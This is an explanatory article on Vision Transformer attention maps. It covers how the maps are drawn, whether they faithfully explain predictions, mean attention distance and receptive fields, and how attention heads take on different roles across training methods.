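# Attention maps in Vision Transformers and the limits of attention as an explanation

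## What is an attention map in a Vision Transformer, and what would make it an explanation?

A Vision Transformer (ViT) is a neural network that classifies an image by cutting it into square patches and passing information between them through an operation called attention. For every pair of patches, attention computes a weight between 0 and 1 that sets how much information one patch receives from the other. Researchers often draw a selection of these weights over the image as a heatmap, called an attention map, and many read its bright areas as the parts that led the model to its answer. *Know Your Attention Maps* (2025), a paper on image segmentation, repeats this view, stating that the maps give insight into how the models reach decisions. Others doubt this reading, in a dispute that began with text models in 2019, when Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace argued that attention is not explanation,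 and later spread to vision models.

The design came from language processing. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced the Transformer for machine translation, and *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) showed that nearly the same network could classify images, with patches in place of words. Until then most image classifiers were convolutional networks. Each unit in the first layer of a convolutional network computes its value from a window of a few pixels, and each unit in the next layer uses a window of those units, so the region of the image that affects a unit grows layer by layer. In a ViT every patch can draw on every other patch from the first layer on, and the network has to learn from data how the patches relate in space.

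### From pixels to a class score

The model ViT-B/16 divides a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels into 224 × 224 / 16² = 196 patches, in a grid of 14 by 14. The B stands for the "Base" size and the 16 for the width of a patch in pixels. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values, which the model multiplies by a learned matrix to get a vector of 768 numbers, the patch token. (The two counts match by coincidence, since Dosovitskiy and colleagues took the width of their vectors from BERT, a text model.) The model then adds a learned vector for the patch's place in the grid, because attention alone ignores order, as Courant, Edberg and colleagues point out in *Transformers and visual Transformers* (2023). It also appends a class token, which brings the total to 197 tokens. The class token starts out the same for every image, and its role is to gather information from the whole sequence,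 according to Caron, Touvron and colleagues in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (2021).

Twelve layers follow, all of the same build but each with its own learned numbers. If z stands for the tokens as they enter a layer, the layer computes

$$z' = \mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(z)) + z$$

$$z'' = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z')) + z'$$

LN (layer normalisation) brings each vector to a standard scale. MSA (multi-head self-attention) is the only step in which tokens exchange information. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron), also called the feed-forward step, processes each token separately. It expands the vector from 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a non-linear function and shrinks the result back to 768. The "+ z" and "+ z′" are residual connections, which add each step's unchanged input to its output, so attention and the MLP only add to a token's existing vector.

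After the twelfth layer, a classifier turns the class token's final vector into one raw score, called a logit, for each class, such as "beagle" or "teapot". The class with the highest logit is the prediction. The classifier does not use the final vectors of the 196 patch tokens.

Some ViTs have no class token and instead classify the average of the final patch tokens. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that the two designs work about equally well once each has a suitable learning rate. Without a class token, there is no class-token attention to draw. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) gets a heatmap from such a model by applying the classifier's weights for one class to each patch token's vector, which gives every patch a score for that class.

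### One row of attention, by hand

Inside a layer, twelve attention computations called heads run side by side. Each head multiplies every token by three learned matrices of its own and so gets three shorter vectors per token, of 768 / 12 = 64 numbers each: a query, a key and a value. *A Saccade-inspired Approach to Image Classification using Vision Transformer Attention Maps* (2026) offers a plain reading of the three. The query is a question, the key measures how relevant a token is to that question, and the value is the information that the token passes on in response. Stack the 197 queries, keys and values as the rows of three matrices Q, K and V, and the output of the head is

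$$\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V, \qquad d = 64$$

The product of Q and the transposed K holds the dot product of every query with every key. Dividing these dot products by √d helps training because, as Courant and colleagues explain, a large d can otherwise leave the softmax with extremely small gradients. Softmax then exponentiates the entries in each row and divides each result by the row's new total. The resulting attention weights are positive and add up to 1 in each row.

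A toy example with arbitrary values has three tokens: the class token and two patches, A and B. Their vectors have d = 4 numbers, and the class token's query is (2, 0, 2, 0).

| Token | Key | Query · key | Divided by √4 | Exponential | Attention weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class token | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0.09, 0, 0, 0) |
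| Patch A | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | (0, 0.1, 0, 0) | (0, 0.07, 0, 0) |
| Patch B | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | (0, 0, 2, 0) | (0, 0, 0.49, 0) |

The exponentials add up to 11.11, and each weight is one exponential divided by that total. The head's output for the class token is the sum of the last column, (0.09, 0.07, 0.49, 0). In a heatmap of this row, A would be almost three times as bright as B, but B added about seven times as much to the output because its value vector is twenty times as long.

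In the full model, for each token, the layer joins the outputs of the twelve heads into 12 × 64 = 768 numbers, multiplies them by another learned matrix and adds the result to the token. Each head has 197 × 197 = 38,809 attention weights for a single image, so the model's 144 heads have about 5.6 million.

### Where the familiar heatmap comes from

The usual heatmap uses 2,352 attention weights. They come from the class token's row in each of the last layer's twelve heads, which has 196 weights once the entry for the class token itself is dropped. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) calls this method raw attention. A common next step, described in the survey *Image Segmentation in Foundation Model Era* (2024), is to average the weights over the heads. The 196 averages are then arranged in the 14 by 14 grid, which bilinear interpolation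 enlarges to the size of the image.

Conventions differ, though. Caron and colleagues draw each last-layer head separately, in its own colour. They also use 8-pixel patches and larger images, so their maps cover 3,600 patches and look far crisper. Dosovitskiy and colleagues used a method called attention rollout to combine the attention weights from all layers. Readers therefore need to check how a paper produced its "attention map".

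Some of what we see in an attention map comes only from how it is drawn. The soft outlines come from interpolation, since the model supplied one number for every 256 pixels. The colours can also mislead. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026), which trains a ViT towards human patterns of attention, rescales each map so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. Uniform attention would give every token a weight of 1/197, or about 0.005. After rescaling, even a map whose weights all lie between 0.0050 and 0.0052 has a bright peak.

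A good reason to pick the last layer is that only the class token reaches the classifier, so the class token's row is the only one of the 197 rows in each last-layer head that can still affect the prediction. That row is also easy to extract, and *Token-Oriented Semantic Communication with Pretrained Vision Transformers* (2026), a paper on communication systems, attributes the wide use of last-layer attention to its simplicity.

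### What the picture leaves out

Chefer and colleagues call it "myopic" to reduce a head to its attention scores. The toy case shows one reason, which is that the map leaves out the value vectors. *The Explainability Illusion* (2026) gives an extreme example. It constructs a one-layer transformer by hand in which all tokens get the same attention weight, yet the class token's output equals the optimal classifier for the paper's task. The attention map is flat for every image, and everything that distinguishes one patch from another is in the value vectors that the head adds up. The construction proves that an optimal classifier can have a flat attention map, but since nobody trained this network, it doesn't show how close real ViTs come to that.

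A last-layer attention map also leaves out the earlier layers. By the time the last layer runs, the eleven layers before it have mixed information between the tokens. The token that began as a dog's ear keeps its place in the grid, but its vector now includes information from elsewhere in the image. *Token-Oriented Semantic Communication* suggests that this may be why last-layer attention is a poor guide to which patches originally contributed, and *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* avoids last-layer maps for similar reasons.

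The heatmap covers only what the last layer's attention adds to the class token. The residual connection also carries what the token gathered in the previous eleven layers towards the classifier. If the token already held enough information to determine the class after the ninth layer, its attention weights in the twelfth could fall on almost any patches without changing the prediction.

The map also doesn't show the feed-forward (MLP) steps. Going by the published sizes, the MLP holds about two thirds of the learned parameters in a layer, while the query and key matrices, which produce the attention weights, hold about one sixth. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026), an audit of how researchers adapt a gradient-based heatmap from convolutional networks, lists other parts of a layer that could be the source of a heatmap: the token features, the attention outputs, the MLP activations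 and the sums after the residual connections.

Finally, a raw attention map does not depend on the class being explained, because the model computes its attention weights before its logits. A photograph of a cat and a dog therefore has the same raw attention map for "cat" as for "dog". Chefer and colleagues call such a heatmap class-agnostic, and they call a heatmap class-specific if it changes with the class being explained. The maps of Caron and colleagues are an extreme case. Their training method, DINO, uses no labels, and their class token has that name only by convention. The maps trace objects strikingly well, but the model makes no class decision for them to explain.

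### Three claims in one picture

People take at least three claims from an attention map: where a head read from, which patches the output depends on, and what path the information from those patches took. Only the first is true by construction, because "reading" from a token means adding its value vector, scaled by the attention weight, to a sum. But this claim holds only for one head in one layer, and it concerns tokens, which after several layers are no longer equivalent to the pixels at their positions. Averaging across heads weakens it further. If one head gives all its weight to patch A and another to patch B, the averaged map shows the weight split evenly between the patches, although neither head split it that way.

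An output depends on a patch if changing the patch would change the output. The direct way to test this is ablation, which means removing or replacing a part and measuring how the output changes. Suppose the logit for "beagle" falls from 9 to 4 when grey covers the ear, but stays at 9 when grey covers the collar. Then this prediction depends far more on the ear than on the collar, whatever attention weights the two had. An attribution gives each patch a score meant to measure its contribution to an output. Anyone who presents an attention map as an attribution is therefore making a claim that ablation can contradict.

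Tracing the path information takes to the prediction requires ablation inside the network. For example, a head in layer 4 might copy information from the ear's token into the collar's token, where the class token picks it up in layer 12, the last layer. The last-layer map would highlight the collar, correctly showing where the last layer read from but missing the prediction's dependence on the ear. Finding the route would require switching off the head in layer 4 and watching the logit fall, but the last-layer map contains no evidence pointing to that head.

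### Faithful or merely plausible

Most of this debate now uses terms from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), which is about language models, but the terms also apply to Vision Transformers. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the model's prediction, and plausible to the degree that it convinces people. It can have either property without the other, and Jacovi and Goldberg regard a plausible but unfaithful explanation as possibly the worst case. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction about reoffending together with an explanation, and trusts that the explanation shows how the model reached the prediction.

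An explanation can measurably help users without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users make better decisions because they trust the sensible-looking highlights and distrust the odd ones, even though the highlights bear no relation to how the model decided.

Attention maps make this confusion easy, because a map shaped like an object looks right. To measure how well their maps matched objects, Caron and colleagues kept the patches that together received 60% of the attention and compared the resulting mask with hand-made object outlines. They used the Jaccard similarity, which is the area two masks share divided by the total area they cover together. For a small ViT with 16-pixel patches, the score was 45.9% after DINO training and 27.3% after training with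 labels. This is solid evidence that DINO's attention follows objects, but it is not evidence of faithfulness, and Caron and colleagues do not claim that it is. A classifier might recognise ships by the water around them, and a faithful heatmap of that classifier would highlight the water and score badly against the ship's outline. For this reason, Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement or human labels.

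They also reject the idea that attention needs no test because it is part of the model's own computation. They write that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that somebody has to verify. Teaching material tends to skip that step. In an otherwise careful derivation of the formula, Courant and colleagues describe the attention matrix as a measure of how important one token is with respect to another, which goes beyond the claim about reading and comes close to the claim about dependence.

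Giving each patch a single score, as any heatmap does, makes sense if some patches matter more than others and their contributions are independent. Jacovi and Goldberg call this the linearity assumption and report it as common practice without endorsing it. The assumption can fail in ordinary images. If either eye is enough for the model to recognise a face, covering one eye has no effect but covering both has a large one, and separate scores for the two eyes cannot express this.

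Every explanation simplifies, so someone will always find an input on which it is wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that using counterexamples to call a method "not faithful" is too easy to be useful. They ask instead how faithful a method is, and for which models, tasks and inputs. Nobody has a direct way to measure this. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, describes the available tests as proxies that rest on different assumptions, and warns that their conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

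## How much of the image does each layer use, compared with a convolutional network?

The heads of a Vision Transformer can read from the whole image even in the first layer, but the design doesn't require them to. Attention weights record where a head reads from, so researchers have used them to measure how far it reads. The results are the main evidence for the common view that ViTs process images globally from the start.

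### Mean attention distance

The usual score is the mean attention distance, which Dosovitskiy and colleagues computed in the first ViT paper. Take a head with attention weights A, in an image of N patches whose centres lie at positions p. The head's score for that image is

$$\bar d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} A_{ij}\,\lVert p_i - p_j\rVert$$

The inner sum is the attention-weighted average distance from token i to the patches it attends to. The outer sum averages over the tokens, and researchers then average over many images.

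If a token gives a weight of 0.8 to an adjacent patch 16 pixels away and 0.2 to a patch 160 pixels away, its mean attention distance is 0.8 × 16 + 0.2 × 160 = 44.8 pixels, although no patch at that distance received any attention. The far patch has a fifth of the weight but contributes 32 of the 44.8 pixels, so a little long-range attention is enough to make a mostly local head appear to attend at medium range.

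High scores are also ambiguous. If a head gives every patch the same weight, its score is the average distance between two randomly chosen patches. On a grid of 14 by 14 patches in a 224-pixel image, this is just under 117 pixels, or about half the image's width. Papers call a head with such a score "global", but this one selects nothing, since every token receives the same average of all the value vectors. A different head might have every token divide its weight equally among the four patches at the centre of the image. That head is highly selective, and it scores about 86 pixels. Many people would call both heads global, and a reader can't tell from the score alone which kind of head produced it.

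A second measure is the entropy of a row of attention weights, −Σ A log A, which is 0 if one patch gets all the weight and reaches its maximum (log 196, about 5.3) if all 196 patches get equal weight. *Growing to See* (Karimi Mamaghan, Kapl and colleagues, 2026) reports both scores and a third, which measures how much the choice of patches depends on which token the query comes from. The third score would be low for both heads above, because within each head all tokens attend to the same patches.

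The class token has no position in the image, so the calculation leaves out its row, which is the one the familiar attention map shows.

### Local and global heads

Dosovitskiy and colleagues computed the distance for 128 images in a model with 16 heads per layer. The heads in the lower layers varied widely. In some, patches attended to much of the image, and in others only to themselves or nearby patches. The distance grew with depth, and most heads in the second half of the network attended widely. They also tested hybrids, in which a ResNet (a convolutional network with residual connections) processes the image before the transformer does. The lower layers of the hybrids had less very local attention. The researchers took this as a sign that local heads may do the same job as early convolutional layers.

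In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) made a larger measurement, using 5,000 images. Their models were trained on JFT-300M, Google's in-house collection of about 300 million labelled images. The two lowest layers again had both local and global heads, while every head in the two highest layers was global.

When the only training data was ImageNet, with 1.3 million images, the lowest layers of the large models, ViT-L/16 and ViT-H/14, did not learn to attend locally. The smaller ViT-B/32 still had heads that did. Raghu and colleagues connect this with accuracy. They note that the large models do much worse without the bigger dataset, and describe ViT-B/32 as performing similarly either way.

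The claim about ViT-B/32 is doubtful because it also benefited from more pre-training data. In the results Dosovitskiy and colleagues report, pre-training on JFT-300M instead of ImageNet raised accuracy by 7.4 points for ViT-B/32, compared with 10.6 points for ViT-L/16.

Experiments that change how local attention is give better evidence that local attention matters. Before the softmax, *ViT-P* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2022) adds 0 to the query-key products for patches inside a window around the token and −100 to those for patches outside it. At the start of training, this makes the outside weights practically zero. The windows differ between the heads of a layer, from 3 by 3 patches up to the whole image, and the −100 shrinks towards 0 during training, so every head can eventually attend anywhere. On CIFAR-100, which has only 50,000 small training images, the windows raised accuracy by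 up to 4 points. Also making the added number depend only on the relative position of two patches brought accuracy to 83.2%, compared with 76.5% for a plain ViT of the same size. An early bias towards local attention therefore helps when data is scarce, even though the model can later undo it.

Chen and colleagues also found that a Base-size ViT has fewer local heads when it is trained on less data, and that its first two layers have none even after pre-training on ImageNet. This conflicts with the ViT-B/32 result above, possibly because they fine-tuned their models on CIFAR before measuring.

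### Do global heads compute different features?

An attention head could use information from distant parts of the image and still produce much the same information as a convolution. To test this, Raghu and colleagues compared the heads of a ViT's first layer with the lower layers of a ResNet, using a similarity measure called centred kernel alignment (CKA).

CKA compares two layers by which images they represent as alike. Run the same m images through both layers and, for each layer, fill an m by m table with the dot products between the images' activation vectors. A large entry means that the layer represents those two images similarly. After centring the tables, which gives K′ and L′, the score is

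$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\mathrm{vec}(K')\cdot\mathrm{vec}(L')}{\lVert \mathrm{vec}(K')\rVert\,\lVert \mathrm{vec}(L')\rVert}$$

where vec lays a table out as one long vector. The score is 1 if the two tables have the same pattern and 0 if the patterns are unrelated. Since the tables have the same size however many units a layer has, CKA can compare a ViT layer with a ResNet layer directly.

Raghu and colleagues sorted the heads by mean attention distance and grouped them into subsets, from the most local to the most global. The most local subset was the most similar to the ResNet's lower layers, and similarity fell steadily as distance grew. Global heads in the first layer therefore compute features that early convolutional layers don't. Raghu and colleagues call this an interventional test, but they only chose which activations to compare and did not change the model. The result shows that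 the features differ, but not whether any prediction depends on them.

They also compared whole networks and found that roughly the lower half of the ResNet's layers resembled the lowest quarter of the ViT's, so the ResNet needs more layers to form similar representations. The last third of the ViT's layers bore little resemblance to any of the ResNet's, probably because those layers mainly process the class token.

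### Effective receptive fields

Mean attention distance has no direct counterpart in a convolutional network, which has no attention weights. The receptive field applies to both. A unit's theoretical receptive field is the region of the image that could affect it at all. For a convolutional network, *Scalable data-driven modeling of microstructure evolution* (2025) gives its width as

$$s = 1 + \sum_{i=1}^{L}(k_i - 1)\prod_{j=1}^{i-1} a_j$$

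where k is the width of a layer's window and a is its stride, the step from one window to the next. Three layers with windows of 3 by 3 and a stride of 1 give 1 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 7 pixels. Strides above 1 make the width grow much faster. By this formula the last layers of ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer model, have a theoretical receptive field over 400 pixels wide, which is more than a 224-pixel image. In a ViT the theoretical field is the whole image from the first layer on, and *DeciMamba* (2024) points out that the concept then tells us little.

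A unit's effective receptive field is the region of the image whose pixels measurably affect the unit's value. Researchers estimate it with gradients, which measure how strongly that value responds to a tiny change in each pixel. *Scalable data-driven modeling*, for example, counts the pixels whose gradient is above 1% of the largest one. Raghu and colleagues took the unit at the centre of each layer's grid, computed the absolute gradient for every pixel, and averaged over channels and 32 images.

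In the ResNet, the effective receptive field was small and grew gradually from layer to layer. In the ViT, it was already larger in the lower layers and became much more global about midway through the network. But the patch at the token's own position kept an outsized influence throughout, because residual connections carry each token's content forward at every step. When Raghu and colleagues measured the output of an attention step before the residual connection added the token back, that patch mattered far less.

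Some of this width comes from the architecture. *Spatial-Mamba* (2024) finds a wide effective receptive field in DeiT-S, a small ViT, before any training. But *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds* (2026) finds that the fields broaden from one layer to the next only in trained ViTs. In untrained ones, the gradient maps look alike in all layers.

### The order depends on training

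The early measurements used models trained on labeled images. *Teaching Matters* (Walmer, Suri and colleagues, 2022) used 5,000 ImageNet images to measure attention distance in ViT-B/16 models trained with six different methods.

| Training method | What the model learns to do | Heads in the last layers |
|---|---|---|
| Full supervision | Predict human labels | All global |
| CLIP | Match images with their captions | All global |
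| DINO | Match different views of one image, without labels | All global |
| MoCo-v3 | Match different views of one image, without labels | All global |
| MAE | Reconstruct hidden parts of the image | Local and global |
| BEiT | Reconstruct hidden parts of the image | Local and global |

Walmer and colleagues suggest that the results in the last two rows arise because a model that has to reconstruct every region needs attention that covers the image in varied ways through the last layer. A further reason applies to BEiT, whose last layers also do the reconstruction, whereas MAE uses a separate network for it.

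All six models had more global heads in the first layers than in the layers just after them, and average distances dipped around layers 3 to 6. Walmer and colleagues present this as a contrast with Raghu and colleagues. The contrast is weaker than it sounds, because Raghu and colleagues plotted only the two lowest and two highest layers and so could not have shown a dip in between. However, Dosovitskiy and colleagues plotted every layer and describe distances that rise with depth for all heads. Their model was trained differently and had more heads per layer, so the order of local and global attention may well vary among supervised models too.

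The training schedule can also change which layers attend most locally. Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues trained 24-layer ViTs with the recipe of DINOv3, a recent successor to DINO. A model that had all 24 layers from the start attended most locally around layer 11 and more broadly after that. Other models started with four layers, and the researchers inserted copies of existing layers during training.

 

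In these grown models, the local phase came much earlier, around layers 3 to 6, although the final architecture and the amount of training data were the same. One of the grown models and the model that had all its layers from the start both reached 82.2% in a nearest-neighbour test on ImageNet, so two networks can be equally accurate even when their local attention occurs at quite different depths.

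The same experiments produced real examples of broad attention that selects little. When Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues grew an MAE model four layers at a time, its attention pattern repeated every four layers. The first layer in each cycle had high attention distance and high entropy, and its attention depended little on the query. The third was the most local, and its attention depended most on the query. Judged by distance alone, the first layer would count as using the most of the image.

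The researchers trained these models themselves on ImageNet, so the layer numbers may not hold for Meta's released DINOv3 models. *RADIO1D* (2026) compares the features of the released DINOv3 with those of SigLIP 2, a model that Google trained on images and text. Neighbouring tokens have similar features in DINOv3, but much less similar features in SigLIP 2. SigLIP 2 also has three unusual tokens, each of which holds enough information about the whole image to classify it well. Neither result measures attention distance, but the three tokens matter for interpreting it, as shown below.

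### How sharp is the contrast with convolution?

Attention can imitate convolution. A 3 by 3 convolution over the patches multiplies each of nine neighbouring vectors by its own matrix and adds the results. Nine heads can do the same if each gives all its weight to the neighbour at one fixed offset, such as "one up, one left", and if the value vectors are long enough. Cordonnier, Loukas and Jaggi analysed this relationship in 2020. Chen and colleagues cite them for the finding that trained ViTs use convolution-like attention in their shallow layers. Walmer and colleagues found heads with a fixed offset in all six of their models.

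Some transformers are local by design. Swin, a widely used variant, computes attention only among patches in the same small window and shifts the windows between layers so that information can cross their borders. *MFil-Mamba* (2026) reports that the effective receptive field of ResNet-50 is highly local, that of DeiT-S covers the image with a strong centre, and that of Swin-T, a small Swin model, is also local.

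A convolutional layer can also draw on distant parts of an image. RepLKNet, from 2022, uses windows of up to 31 by 31 units. On a grid of 14 by 14 patches, a window 27 wide would be enough to connect every pair of positions in a single layer. The contrast between local convolution and global attention is therefore fair for a ResNet and a standard ViT, but not for the two families in general. The two operations still differ in that a convolution applies the same learned weights to every image, whereas an attention head computes its weights from each image's queries and keys.

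### Why reading from afar is not the same as depending on it

Dosovitskiy and colleagues call attention distance analogous to receptive field size, and *DeciMamba* uses it to measure the effective receptive field. But a unit's receptive field is the part of the input that affects it, and attention distance, like an attention map, ignores the value vectors. If a head gives 0.9 of its weight to a patch 160 pixels away and the rest to the token's own patch, its attention distance is 144 pixels, even if the far patch's value vector is so short that it adds almost nothing to the output.

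In the last layer of a model with a class token, the patch tokens' rows of the attention matrix can no longer affect the prediction. Mean attention distance averages over these rows, so the finding that the last layer's heads are all global describes attention that has no effect on the predicted class.

A similar doubt applies to the layers before it. Raghu and colleagues compared the length of each token's vector on the residual connection with the length of the vector each step adds to it. In the first half of the network, patch tokens changed a good deal and the class token changed little, while in the second half this was reversed. So patch tokens change least in the layers where most heads are global.

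Raghu and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on single tokens. In a ViT with a class token, patch tokens from the upper layers did poorly at predicting the image's class, although some heads had been attending across the whole image for many layers. In a ViT that classifies the average of its patch tokens, single tokens from the upper layers did well. Global attention evidently doesn't guarantee that a token ends up with global content, and whether it does seems to depend heavily on which tokens the model uses for classification.

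Attention can also go to tokens whose content hardly matters. Some models, including DINOv3, have registers, extra tokens that don't represent any patch. *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers* (2026) finds that the class token in a small DINOv3 model gives 28.7% of its attention to registers at layer 11. Replacing the registers' content with its average made the last layer's attention pattern diverge from the original by only 0.001, while replacing it with zeros caused a divergence of 0.177. The pattern therefore depends on the registers holding typical values, but hardly on what they hold for a particular image.

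Attention distance can also understate how much of the image a head uses. A head that attends only to neighbouring patches may still bring in distant content, because earlier layers have already mixed the tokens. If the neighbour is one of SigLIP 2's three summarising tokens, the attention would count as local but give access to information about the whole image. Twelve layers of strictly local heads could also pass information 12 × 16 = 192 pixels across the image, at one patch per layer.

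This may help to explain a result in another study. *From Local Cues to Global Percepts* (2025) tests how sensitive models are to the overall arrangement of an image. MAE models remained sensitive to this arrangement across their layers, while DINOv2 did significantly worse despite learning from 142 million images. Yet MAE is one of the two methods whose late heads Walmer and colleagues found to be less global. The comparison is loose because they measured the original DINO rather than DINOv2, but it does not support the idea that longer attention distances mean greater use of global structure.

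Effective receptive fields come closer to measuring dependence because they track the influence of pixels through every step, including the value vectors and residual connections. But they measure only the response to tiny changes, and usually the response of a unit inside the network rather than the prediction. Testing whether a prediction depends on distant content requires ablation, such as replacing distant patches with patches from another image.

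## Do attention heads take on different roles?

The heads in a ViT layer have the same structure and differ only in their learned matrices, so any difference in their roles has to come from training. Researchers who report such differences call them head specialisation, but they use the term to mean at least three different things.

| What sets the head apart | Example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
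| Where it attends | Always the patch just above the current one | Attention weights averaged over many images with varied content |
| What it attends to | Patches that show an animal, wherever it is | Attention weights compared with object outlines, image by image |
| What it writes into the token | The colour of whatever it attends to | The vectors the head adds to the token, compared across images |

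Attention weights cannot show what information a head adds, because that also depends on the value vectors. Two heads might have the same attention map for a photograph of a dog, while one adds information about the dog's colour and the other about its shape. Attention weights also cannot show whether a prediction depends on a head. Testing that requires ablation, which means disabling the head and measuring how the prediction changes.

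### Heads with a fixed position

Roles based on position are the easiest to demonstrate. Walmer and colleagues took the attention maps of all patch tokens over 5,000 images, shifted each map to center the current token, and averaged the maps of each head. The content around a token varies from image to image and largely averages out, which leaves the head's tendency to attend at a certain distance or in a certain direction.

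Some heads attended almost only to the token's own position, and others to the whole neighbourhood around it. A few attended to a neighbourhood stretched along the row or column. The fixed-offset heads mentioned earlier attended to a spot on one side of the token. Walmer and colleagues argue that a ViT needs these heads because a head that covers the neighbourhood evenly can detect that an eye is near a beak, but not which is higher. A convolution can detect such relative positions by design.

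All 20 models in an enlarged collection had offset heads, mostly in the first three to six layers, but also deeper in MAE and BEiT. This makes it plausible that ViTs need these heads, but the study did not test this by removing them or training a model without them.

### Object outlines without labels

Much of the interest in what heads attend to goes back to DINO, a label-free training method from Caron and colleagues. DINO trains a student network to reproduce the output of a teacher network on other crops of the same image. The teacher receives only large crops, while the student also receives small ones, and the teacher's weights are a moving average of the student's. The training uses no object outlines, yet the class token's attention in the last layer traced objects, and different heads picked out different things in one photograph, including a small flag.

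On the Jaccard measure described earlier, a small ViT scored 22.0% untrained and 27.3% after training with labels. This training therefore only slightly improved the match between the last layer's attention and the objects.

Walmer and colleagues repeated the measurement in every layer of their six ViT-B/16 models, using object outlines for about 5,300 images. In all six, the overlap levelled off around layers 3 to 6. MoCo-v3, MAE and BEiT each had heads that matched objects about as well as DINO's did, so this behavior is not unique to DINO.

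In the supervised model and CLIP, the overlap fell around the middle of the network. Attention there moved to a few scattered patches, which were the same across many heads and layers but differed from image to image. High-norm tokens, discussed in a later section, are a likely cause. Walmer and colleagues suggest that scene analysis is complete by these layers, which then compute the final decision. That is a conjecture, but the features of both models kept improving in these layers, so low overlap does not mean that the model has lost information about the object.

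These curves show only the head in each layer that best matches the outlines. Taking the best of twelve raises the score even if the heads differ only by chance, and a typical head may do much worse. Nozawa, Lin and Ng (2026) avoid this in *Training Vision Transformers to Focus* by averaging the last layer's maps over all heads. They compared the averaged maps from four large released models with outlines of ImageNet objects. The overlap was 38.2% for DeiT III, which learned from labels, 47.1% for CLIP, 52.4% for DINOv2 and 53.7% for DINOv2 with registers. This agrees with Walmer and colleagues' results for the last layers. But the models also learned from very different datasets, so the training method may not explain the whole gap.

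### Labelling what a CLIP head writes

*Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023) uses text to find out what attention heads contribute to CLIP's image vectors. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, and training pushes the vector of an image towards the vector of its caption, so the dot product of an image vector and a sentence vector measures how well the two match. The same comparison works for a part of the image vector, such as a single head's contribution.

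Their method starts by splitting the image vector into parts. Because of the residual connections, the class token's final vector is its starting vector plus everything the layers added. CLIP then multiplies this vector by a matrix P, which maps it into the space it shares with text. If we treat the scale set by the final layer normalisation as a constant for the given image, the image vector r is a sum:

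$$r = P z^{(0)} + \sum_{l} P a^{(l)} + \sum_{l} P m^{(l)}$$

Here a and m are the vectors that the attention step and the MLP of layer l add to the class token. The attention part splits further, by head h and by the token i that the head read from:

$$P a^{(l)} = \sum_{h}\sum_{i} A_i^{(l,h)}\, P\, W^{(l,h)} z_i^{(l-1)}$$

A is the class token's attention weight on token i, and W is the matrix that turns the token into a value vector and maps that vector back to full width. Each term includes the value vector, which an attention map leaves out. Summing the terms over i gives one vector per head and image, which is the head's direct contribution to the image vector.

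The next step is to describe these vectors in words. Gandelsman and colleagues had ChatGPT write about 3,500 general image descriptions. For each head, they took the dot product of every description with the head's vector for each of many ImageNet images. Their algorithm, TextSpan, picks the description whose dot products vary most across the images. The following numbers are invented:

| Description | Red car | Red flower | Blue car | Blue flower | Variance |
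|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A photograph" | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| "A red object" | 3 | 3 | −1 | −1 | 4 |
| "A car" | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.04 |

TextSpan picks "a red object" over "a photograph". "A photograph" has the highest dot products, but they are the same for every image, so they don't show how the images differ. TextSpan then subtracts the direction of "a red object" from the head's vectors and from the remaining descriptions, and searches again. Little of the remaining variation matches a near-synonym such as "something crimson", so the next pick has to describe some other variation.

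Gandelsman and colleagues read the resulting lists and named the heads. They found heads for colour, shape, texture, number of objects and geographical location, among others. When they searched for similar images using only the colour head's vectors, the results shared the colours of the query image.

They also tested which parts of the sum matter, using mean ablation. This replaces a part with its average over many images, which removes what it contributes about the particular image but keeps its typical size. They measured accuracy on ImageNet without further training, by choosing the class whose description best matched the image. Replacing the MLP terms of all layers lowered accuracy by only 1 to 3 percentage points. Most of the direct contribution came from attention in the last four layers, so they labelled the heads in those layers. The large model, ViT-L/14, has 64 such heads.

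The MLPs may still be essential despite this result, because the ablation replaced only what they add directly to the image vector. Heads in later layers still received tokens that earlier MLPs had processed. Similarly, a head's label describes only what the head adds directly to the final vector, not what it passes to later layers.

The best support for the labels comes from a test on misleading cues. The Waterbirds dataset pastes pictures of water birds and land birds onto backgrounds of water or land, and CLIP often confuses a bird's kind with its background. Gandelsman and colleagues ablated the direct contributions of heads whose descriptions concerned location. In ViT-L/14, this raised accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background from about 48% to about 73%. The researchers had used the labels to predict the model's behaviour, and the prediction could have failed. However,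 they chose the heads by hand, and the improvement does not show that these heads contribute only location information.

Some heads had no coherent list of descriptions. Gandelsman and colleagues offer three explanations: a head may have no single role, the 3,500 descriptions may not include the right one, or several heads may have a recognisable role only when taken together.

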